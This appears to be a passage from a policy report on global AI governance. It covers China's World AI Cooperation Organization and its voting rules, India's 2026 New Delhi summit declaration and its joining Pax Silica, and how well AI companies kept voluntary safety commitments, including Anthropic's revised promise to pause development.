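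The index is less precise, because it subtracts safety from development, so a body that cares a great deal about both can get the same score as one that cares about neither. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team coded WAICO from China's announcement, whereas several of the comparison texts were finished laws and treaties, and they acknowledge that early declarations tend to be broad. They also gave WAICO one point out of five for formal machinery, because most of it did not yet exist in June 2026. The July agreement has since set out much of it in writing.

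### The founding agreement

The agreement is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has reviewed it article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI, which leaves autonomous weapons, and China's position on them, to the talks in Geneva. Its listed functions include matching supply and demand for AI between members, building skills, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source software.

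A Council of the member states makes the decisions. At least two-thirds of all members must be present, and they must first try to reach consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision. The table shows how many votes would be enough if only the minimum number of members attended and all of them voted.

| Member states | Minimum attendance | Votes needed |
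|---|---|---|
| 3, enough for the agreement to enter into force | 2 | 2 |
| 29, the first signatories | 20 | 14 |
| 38, the later total of signatories | 26 | 18 |

The Council would need two votes if the organization had three members and 14 if it had 29, because two-thirds of two is 1.33 and two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras gives the figures as one and 13, and warns that with three members a single state could decide. A tiny membership is still a concern, because the agreement needs only three ratifications and nobody knows when the other signatories will complete theirs.

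These voting rules give China no veto. If all 38 signatories ratified, attended and voted, China would need twelve other states to join it to block a proposal. This is a real concession, since a founder interested only in control would have asked for a veto, or for votes in proportion to financial contributions, as at the World Bank. It is unclear how much influence China gives up in practice, because the Council votes only when consensus has failed, and a government that relies on Chinese loans or equipment may not want to vote against China.

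Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes and another for the least developed countries. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the money doesn't distort the organisation's purposes. WAICO may also earn revenue from joint projects. So Chinese AI companies could pay for programmes that teach officials to use Chinese AI, if the Council agreed.

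Magliveras mentions a Secretariat but no rule about who appoints its head or how many of its officials may come from the host country. SESEC reported in the summer that the leadership was still unsettled. This gap is serious because, as found earlier, UN institutions drifted from their members' wishes partly because of their staffing rules. A Secretariat in Shanghai with mostly Chinese staff would probably draft the papers, and a small delegation from Lesotho or Laos would then have to comment on them.

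Members can leave on a year's notice. SESEC adds that the Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC does not mention companies, scholars or campaign groups, which may speak at the UN's Global Dialogue.

### Who signed, and what they wanted

SESEC lists 37 members of WAICO, of which sixteen are in Asia (where it counts Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they hold nearly half of the world's land and people, though China and Russia account for a large part of both. Even if all 37 belonged to the Group of 77, they would make up less than 30% of that group, and some, such as Russia and Serbia, don't belong to it. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Bangladesh are not on SESEC's list.

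Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing. That was a fair description at the time, but events in July made it out of date. Another of his judgements has held up better. He expected developing countries to use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without adopting all of China's ideas about state control, and to keep dealing with the United States and the European Union.

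Kazakhstan's draft decision, quoted in Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, gave the reasons for joining as access to a forum for exchanging good practice, help with building capacity and a smaller technological gap. The ministry invited public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing, so the comments are unlikely to have changed much. Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed the agreement in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). He also signed a statement in Washington on AI, minerals, chips and supply chains, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*.

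Serbia, another founder of WAICO, also co-chairs the Global Partnership on AI, a group based on democratic values, according to Alo's *Jovanović u Ženevi*, a Serbian news report. China itself signed India's New Delhi declaration in February alongside the United States. Governments join these bodies because membership places little burden on them and they can belong to several at once, so any single signature is weak evidence of loyalty.

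Russia joined the organisation partly to promote its products in foreign markets. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that taking part would help with this and that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). A would-be exporter wants different things from the organisation than Lesotho or Togo does, so the members, like the countries of the Global South, are not a single constituency.

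*China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. But China proposed WAICO in July 2025, before Washington launched Pax Silica that December. Rivalry with Pax Silica may explain why Beijing hurried to gather signatures in 2026, but it doesn't explain why China proposed WAICO.

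By signing, the governments gave a limited mandate. They agreed to let a Council in which they sit take certain decisions, and they can withdraw, but they did not authorise China's ambassador to speak for them. That difference could shrink in practice. Basu expects China to use WAICO to settle positions among its members before UN meetings, and Magliveras asks how the UN could leave the organisation out of its deliberations if it produced real rules. A text adopted by the Council would have the consent of its member governments, unlike a speech by Xi.

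### What China has delivered

By May 2026 the Group of Friends had held four open meetings and three training workshops in China. Fu said nearly 200 representatives had attended the workshops, or about 65 each time. That averages two or three people for each of the group's eighty members over two years. A fourth workshop, run with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, was due in Zhejiang at the end of that month. These figures come from the ministry and are modest enough to be credible, but they cover only attendance, and there is no sign of how the officials used the training at home.

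In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). That is 1,000 a year, roughly ten times the rate of the workshops so far. Divided among the Group of 77's members, it comes to fewer than eight places per country a year, or about 27 if only the other 37 signatories of WAICO shared them. A place may mean a week of lectures. Eight well-chosen people can matter in a small ministry, but they are too few to supply a country's hospitals, schools and firms with engineers.

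It is also unclear how much of this is new. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Central European institute CEIAS, the institute's researcher Veronika Blablová calls WAICO mostly a container for AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. The publication also lists Xi's other promises, including cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system that uses AI. Basu names two centres that already exist, one with Laos and one for the BRICS group of large developing economies.

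Open-weight models are probably worth far more to users than any of this. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. A university in Senegal can retrain such a model on Wolof text without asking permission. It pays for computers and electricity but owes the developer no fee, and the developer cannot switch the model off later. Alicia García Herrero, chief economist for Asia Pacific at the bank Natixis, writes in the same collection that recent Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 come close to the best quality at a fraction of Western list prices. Blablová thinks that unpredictable American policy, including brief export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, has made China look like the steadier supplier.

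These releases are much weaker evidence of motive. Chinese companies, not WAICO, publish the weights, and a bank in Frankfurt can download them as freely as a clinic in Lusaka. The releases are also part of a strategy, which García Herrero describes as an attempt to make Chinese models the world's default and take market share and pricing power from American rivals. China would encourage open weights even if it only wanted to beat the United States.

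The companies have gained little, because they can't charge much for models that anyone can use. García Herrero points to shrinking margins and falling share prices among listed Chinese AI firms even as their models improve, and she doubts that they can pay for the race indefinitely. Users who depend on continued access to free models should worry about the suppliers' finances as well as their politics.

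The Chinese state's gains are less visible in accounts. Blablová expects WAICO to give Beijing more partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and openings for Chinese AI. Standards would spread more through equipment and models than through documents. A country that builds its hospital records around one supplier's formats, for example, will have a practical reason to vote for those formats later. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues in the collection that whoever trains the officials and convenes the meetings gradually shapes what governments regard as normal practice, even without winning a formal decision.

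### Where China's interests and theirs differ

The clearest conflict is over dependence on suppliers. Basu reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies hold critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in South-East Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage over how those systems run. He mentions allegations that some of the equipment has back doors for espionage. He also concedes that Chinese offers are often cheaper and quicker to deploy than Western ones, and a government can sensibly accept some dependence to get a network it could not otherwise afford. American suppliers raise the same problem. At New Delhi a White House adviser said he wanted the world to use American AI from the chips up.

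A seller gains when its buyers find it hard to switch to a competitor, which is against the buyers' interests. Open weights make it easier to switch models, but not chips, data centres or networks. The agreement aims to make members' systems work together, which could help buyers switch, or could tie them in more tightly if the common standards are Chinese. SESEC regards this as an open question. Magliveras's account of the agreement mentions no rule that members may move their data and software to a competitor without penalty. Such a rule would work against China's interests as a seller.

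Governments in developing countries disagree with their own citizens about censorship more than they disagree with China. Basu warns that a language model from any company in China might automatically suppress material on, for example, the right to protest, wherever people used it. Basu gives no test results for this prediction. Engineers can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of its restrictions, but a ministry short of engineers will more likely use the model unchanged. Some ministries would not mind the restrictions. Basu notes that Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia increasingly block content or shut down the internet, largely for domestic reasons. When China defends each state's right to control information, it may represent those governments quite faithfully without representing their countries' journalists at all.

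Binding duties on the largest AI developers would also fall unevenly. China has several such developers and most members of WAICO have none, so a duty to test models before release would protect these members while Chinese firms paid for the tests. Such tests are needed. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and she suggests that WAICO could do good by promoting stricter tests. The agreement lists safe and trustworthy AI among its purposes, but Magliveras reports no obligation on any company.

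Beijing is unlikely to press for binding rules against the most extreme risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators still concentrated on keeping AI output within state content rules. According to the report, proposals about losing control of advanced AI would probably gain little support from these regulators, while joint work against the use of AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks seemed more promising. Developing countries' governments put capacity-building ahead of safety in the UN consultations, so they do not appear to be pushing China towards strict duties. Until some of them ask for binding rules on developers, China's reluctance does not go against their stated wishes.

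China's place in the group it champions is open to question. Chinese diplomats can point to real common ground, since China too was largely absent when Western governments wrote the early rules for the internet, and it still faces American limits on the chips it may buy. But Xinhua, in the same report that carried Xi's appeal to the Global South, called China a global leader in AI, with core AI industries worth about $175 billion in 2025 and more than 6,200 companies. SESEC describes the technical abilities of most other members as limited. China needs to export AI, so its interests may differ from those of a country such as Zambia, which needs to import it on good terms.

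China will have to take a position on this when WAICO's Council sets members' annual contributions. The Council may consider each member's level of development, so China could ask to pay less as a developing country or agree to pay more as the richest member.

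## India at the New Delhi summit

India claimed to speak for developing countries when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the opening session that hosting was "not only a matter of pride for India but also for the Global South", according to Voice&Data's *PM Modi unveils global MANAV vision at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In the leaders' session, he asked for the Global South's aspirations and priorities to be at the centre of AI governance, according to an official summary, PMIndia's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

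The Indian government was open about what it wanted for itself. According to the official account of the opening, PMIndia's *PM inaugurates India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), one of the summit's aims was to "position India as a leader in the field of AI". Modi praised three Indian companies that had launched AI models during the event, and invited the world to design in India and deliver to humanity. A clinic in Nepal might gain a lot from a cheap Indian model, but India, like China, hopes to sell AI to the countries it speaks for.

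### Who gave India the role

Developing countries did not appoint India to speak for them and could not have dismissed it. *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto da IA de 2026* (2026), by the Brazilian digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, describes the summit as a diplomatic event that the Indian government would hold as a continuation of the British and French summits.

The countries India spoke for had some say in the preparations. Seven working groups drafted the summit's initiatives, and Brazil's foreign ministry said it was helping with two of the products: a repository of projects for increasing trust in AI and a guidance note on governance (Correia, 2026, *Lula vai à Ásia para fortalecer parcerias*). This consultation was worth something, but Brazil gave India no instructions.

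Endorsing the closing declaration could count as approving, after the event, of India speaking for other states. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 states, the European Union and IFAD, a UN fund for farming in poor countries. Excluding China, 38 of those states belong to the Group of 77, less than a third of its members. The list includes 12 of Africa's 54 states, but not Nigeria or South Africa. Some governments may have stayed away for lack of staff or money, so a missing name is not necessarily an objection. The states that endorsed the declaration agreed to its wording, which contains nothing about India speaking for anyone.

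### The text of the declaration

The declaration is short and follows the seven themes of the working groups. It does not mention the Global South, developing countries or the United Nations. The closest it comes is "all countries", "shared developmental aspirations" and "existing international and other initiatives". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The endorsers "take note" of something six times, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without promising to support it. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the declaration places no duty on any company.

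The New Delhi declaration also makes no reference to AI safety, compared with 15 references in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and six in the Paris text, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

Other speakers for the same constituency had asked for more. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil called in his summit speech for the UN to lead AI governance, as ANBA's *Brazil’s Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* reported, and drew attention to China's plan for WAICO. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* lists what the research group wants, but it was published after the summit. In India, the Internet Freedom Foundation mapped the summit's programme, and Alanoca and Okolo cite the mapping as evidence that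 the organisers' talk of "democratization" left little room for redistributing power or holding anyone accountable.

| Who | What they wanted | Nearest wording in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's government | Global governance of AI led by the UN | "existing international and other initiatives" |
| Research ICT Africa | Accountability for present harms, such as targeted hate and damage to elections | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI"; "industry-led voluntary measures" |
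| Research ICT Africa | A data exchange through which local-language broadcasters and archives keep control of their material | "locally relevant innovation" |
| Indian digital rights advocates | Redistribution of power, and real accountability | "multistakeholder engagement" |

TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, reached much the same view. Its *AI Impact Summit 2026* describes the outcome as a convergence of ideas rather than a commitment to action or accountability.

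India had endorsed a stronger statement seven months earlier. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, which includes both India and Brazil, called on the UN to lead the writing of global rules for AI (Dias, 2026, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*). According to BRICS Brasil, the website of that year's Brazilian presidency, the members also wanted each country to set its own rules and develop its own technology. The New Delhi text retains only a mention of "respecting national sovereignty".

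Leaving out the UN did little practical harm, since its scientific panel and Global Dialogue went ahead without any help from New Delhi. The declaration also promises none of the finance or technology transfer that the Group of 77 asks for, which is a larger loss.​

### Why the United States and China both signed

The New Delhi text's weak wording brought in more governments. About 60 states endorsed the Paris text in 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Every G7 member endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China and Russia. Counts of endorsers range from 88 in the days after the summit to 92 by March, probably because some joined late.

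The American delegation could accept the text because it required nothing. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary. The emphasis on spreading AI also suited the United States, which had come to promote its chips, cloud services and models. China could welcome the references to sovereignty and open-source AI.

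India may have had no better option. Before the summit began, Brazilian diplomats expected a short declaration, because only a short one could win consensus. The United States, whose companies control most of the advanced chips that developing countries want to buy, would probably not have signed a text that put the UN in the lead. But an American signature on a text without obligations gives those countries nothing they can enforce.

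India gave up little in the compromise. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in its technology ministry, said in June that it was "not yet time" to regulate AI and that India had long held this position, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Only successive drafts could show whether Indian negotiators pushed for a reference to the UN and dropped it, or never wanted one.

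India also had its own reason to keep the United States satisfied. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, had said that India would be invited to join the American-led Pax Silica, so India was waiting to join while it steered a declaration that the United States had to find acceptable. This doesn't prove that the prospect of membership affected the declaration, since a host that cared only about consensus might have produced the same text.

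### What India obtained

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, the day after the leaders met. The initiative's declaration commits signatories to cooperate on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to reduce their reliance on vulnerable suppliers. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, describes the initiative as the front end of an American effort to spread American technology and contain China's.

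Sources disagree on how many members Pax Silica had by then. The Wire, an Indian news site, called India the tenth signatory, while Dias gives the total as twelve. Ten looks right. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, names seven signatories at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026), those seven signed a new declaration with Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India when the founders met in San Francisco in November 2026. Dias's figure may include governments that had taken part without signing.

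Later totals also differ because the Pax Silica declaration is easy to confuse with a separate June statement on "AI opportunity". By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories of the declaration and 35 of the statement. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan as members. The small gap between that count and ITIF's 25 probably depends on how each treats the EU and Taiwan.

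Alongside its accession, India signed a bilateral AI partnership with the United States. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reported that the two governments rejected a "paralysis of fear" and pledged to align their regulatory systems and strengthen supply chains for semiconductors and energy. The agreements followed a bad year in relations between the two countries. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, thinks the agreements helped renew the technology relationship. Roy's *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026) connects them to disputes over trade and oil. At the signing, Gor told reporters that an American tariff cut for India was coming.

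The gain in access to chips is harder to measure. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in the second tier of a rule on exports of advanced chips, so Indian buyers would need licences. Washington withdrew the rule that May, nine months before India joined Pax Silica, so joining did not remove it. Bhandari notes that the initiative promises trusted partners access to the full range of American AI technology, so far with no licensing requirement, but warns that the details are not yet settled.

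Singh and colleagues put the investment announcements at more than $200 billion. Two Indian conglomerates account for nearly all of that, Reliance with $110 billion over seven years and Adani with $100 billion by 2035. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. These plans are for data centres in India, which may create jobs there but will also strain the country's resources. The same collection includes an estimate that data centres' annual water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, much of it in cities already short of water.

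### Two readings of the summit

James Görgen, a Brazilian specialist in public policy, gives the harshest account in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*. He accepts that India had the legitimacy to speak for a large part of the Global South, but argues that it used this standing to produce a text without technology transfer or limits on the market power of large companies, then showed its real priority by joining Pax Silica. In his view, developing countries signed principles about AI for all while a small group decided who would receive the chips. He points to a "concierge service" through which American diplomats would help allied countries buy advanced semiconductors.

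The contrast between the New Delhi declaration and Pax Silica is too sharp in one respect. Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused, and critics say the same of the declaration. India exchanged one set of non-binding promises for another, although the second came from the government that controls chip exports.

Görgen also writes that Lula was reluctant to sign because the text did not mention multilateralism or the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it at the last minute. He names no source. Dias repeats the story but attributes it to Görgen, so the second account does not corroborate the first. The story is plausible because Lula had publicly argued for a UN-led system on the day the leaders met. Even if the story is wrong, Brazil certainly asked for a UN-led system and endorsed a text that did not mention the UN.

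Brazil's government had its own interests in New Delhi. After his speech, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and discussed attracting data centres to Brazil. Brazil and India also signed a digital partnership and agreed on critical minerals, with a target of $20 billion in trade. Brazil's objection to the declaration is good evidence that developing countries disagreed about the UN's role, but it doesn't make Brazil their true representative. According to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, Brazil wants rules based on rights and clearer duties for large technology companies, whereas India regards those companies as "essential infrastructure".

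Defenders of the summit point first to its agenda. Singh and colleagues argue that India established wider access to AI as a proper subject for a global summit and showed that a developing country can set the terms. This is partly an insider's view, because Carnegie India helped build one of the summit's platforms, as the collection discloses. India also continued a shift that was already under way, though it went further than France had. References to safety had been falling since Bletchley, and the Paris declaration had addressed the digital divide.

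That shift closely matched the priorities of developing countries' governments, which had ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultations, but it matched those of their civil society less closely. Research ICT Africa wants to keep safety on the agenda and have safety work deal with harms that people in Africa already face.

Attendance is a stronger point in India's favour. Krishnan described opening the summit to the public as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings estimated that 300,000 people visited, half the official figure but still a very large crowd. But most of the visitors were presumably Indian, and the dates overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some foreigners away. Apar Gupta, an Indian lawyer whom Dias quotes, objected that the format gave multinational companies the same standing as sovereign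 governments.

The last argument for India is that it showed other developing countries a way to obtain chips. The World Bank classified all nine governments that had signed Pax Silica before India as high-income. India was the first that was not, and if it could join without giving up its ties to BRICS, other developing countries might too.

### What has happened since February

By late June, the countries taking part in Pax Silica or its statement on AI opportunity included Argentina, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The timing is consistent with India having made it easier for them to join. But the United States was looking for minerals and manufacturing sites, and it might have invited these countries anyway. Evidence that India had lobbied for them would be more convincing, especially since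 each new member competes with India for data centres.

India's known requests in Washington were about its own access to AI. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) reported that Indian officials warned in June that sudden export restrictions could cut off AI systems that public services had come to depend on. Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had assured them that access, once provided, would continue. Nobody has published a written guarantee, and a spoken one is easy to give. Krishnan did not mention any request for the same assurance to countries outside the group.

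The June *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which India signed with 34 others, suggests how Washington sees the arrangement. In the text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support "pro-growth" regulation and plan to expand access to computing power. They will also explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. This could give India a share in the sales, while countries that only buy could get more choice, or just one more bloc of sellers.

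The best documented of the platforms promised in February is the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of case studies of AI in public services, farming and health. It had entries by April. One describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. This is a small but real example of what India said the summit was for. According to the same essay, the Commons still needs a permanent institution and steady funding, and could become an unreliable archive without them.

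The evidence for the others is thinner. In April, Singh and colleagues still described the Trusted AI Commons, the declaration's shared collection of safety tests, as a proposal from the working group. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the initiative closest to the promise of affordable access, had been endorsed by 25 countries and organisations, compared with about 90 for the declaration. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* had warned of this pattern of many new charters and platforms with little follow-through. Even a well-kept library of case studies would not give a ministry the computers it needs to replicate the projects described.

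India's own position has meanwhile become firmer. On 15 November it signed a declaration in San Francisco that provides for five working groups, on subjects including supply chains, security and policies favourable to innovation. Fifteen or so later members of Pax Silica, including the developing countries that joined in the summer, were not among the ten signatories. India therefore has a seat that they lack, and could use it to ask for cheaper computing power or guaranteed supply on their behalf. Because such a request would lose India some goodwill in Washington, it would be better evidence of whom India serves than the speeches in New Delhi were.

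## AI companies and their summit promises

The AI companies that came to New Delhi claim a larger constituency than India does. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said his company rests on the principle that AI should advance "human progress, not peril", according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks.

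The companies have no mandate from humanity, and their leaders disagree about what it needs. Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%. Sundar Pichai of Google told the Paris summit in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. In New Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that people would probably need superintelligence, AI far more capable than they are, to work out new ways of governing. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics".

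Anthropic has at least written its claim to serve the public into its corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public mission against financial returns. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board, even now that the company has sold shares to the public. This lets the trustees restrain the managers, but the public does not choose the trustees.

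### Seats at the leaders' table

Microsoft and Meta wrote accounts of their safety policies for the Bletchley summit in 2023, and companies signed their own commitments in Seoul six months later. The guests at the G7 leaders' lunch at Évian included executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. Regulation was one of the subjects, so the executives were advising on rules for their own companies.

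The G7 has its own reporting scheme for these companies, the Hiroshima AI Process, which publishes their full answers to a long safety questionnaire online. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have filed reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have not. The leaders did not mention the scheme in their texts from Évian, and so missed an easy chance to press the companies that had not filed. Nothing suggests that the lunch guests caused the omission.

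Some companies also act through an association, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on managing severe risks. In 2025 its members agreed to warn each other about flaws in their safeguards, attempts to break into their models, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not name the firms or describe the incidents. These exchanges may well make the public safer, but nobody outside can check how much the members tell each other.

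### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included having testers attack their models to find flaws, protecting the models' weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and publishing what their models can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

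In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked for themselves whether companies had kept their commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, so the evidence predates every frontier model now on sale.

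OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership helped companies pass one indicator, on sharing information about risks, but that indicator is worth only about three points. Early signatories also scored better, and Wang and colleagues suspect that their ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments, in which case the promises changed less than a reader might infer from the scores.

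The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies average 17%.) Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. But the scores measure disclosure, and a company might guard its weights well while saying little about how, since a detailed description would help thieves. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect.

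High scores should also be interpreted carefully. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that produced neither passed automatically. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology. This pattern is consistent with companies keeping promises when doing so also helps sales, though vague wording made several indicators hard to score.

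### Promises in Seoul

Sixteen companies made more demanding commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. "In the extreme", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

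By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's evidence runs to 3 June 2026 but covers only nine companies, including seven that had signed. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not, sixteen months after the deadline.

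In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers accept that a young industry will score poorly against older ones, so a more useful figure is the 54% a company would have scored by copying its competitors' best practice on every criterion. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as halting development, which makes it very hard to show that a company broke its word.

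Companies have a legal reason to keep their promises vague. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one.

The Seoul text also favours some countries over others. Companies may withhold sensitive details from the public but should still share them with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". The most capable models come from the United States and China, so the government of Ghana or Bangladesh would depend on what the US or Chinese government chose to pass on.

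### Promises in New Delhi

The companies' promises at the New Delhi summit come closer to what developing countries asked for. Frontier AI companies and several Indian developers, including Sarvam, made two commitments, which India's technology minister presented as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). They promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to test how well their systems work in more languages and cultural settings.

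Both commitments would be useful. Kenya's labour ministry cannot see which tasks Kenyan workers give to a chatbot, but the company that owns the chatbot can. Better testing in Swahili or Bengali could reveal failures that tests in English miss. But the commitments require little that a company would refuse to do on commercial grounds. The companies want customers who speak these languages, and Anthropic had been publishing usage statistics in its Economic Index since February 2025.

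The statistics are due by the next summit in the series, so no company is late yet. The test results have no deadline, and each company may choose which languages, benchmarks and systems to test. A company could keep its promise by testing one model in a few widely spoken languages that it already handles well. A published score for a language in which the company's product performs badly would be more informative.

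### The promise to pause

A company that halts work on a dangerous model loses money and falls behind competitors, while the benefit goes mostly to people who own none of its shares. Pausing is therefore the clearest issue on which the companies' interests differ from humanity's. Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time.

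On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with a promise that depends on its competitors. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial of whether they would help someone make a weapon gave unclear results. Second, governments had turned towards growth and competition. Third, no single company could provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible.

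Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out when the company would still delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or greatly speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Promise before February 2026 | Promise now |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
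| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | No promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

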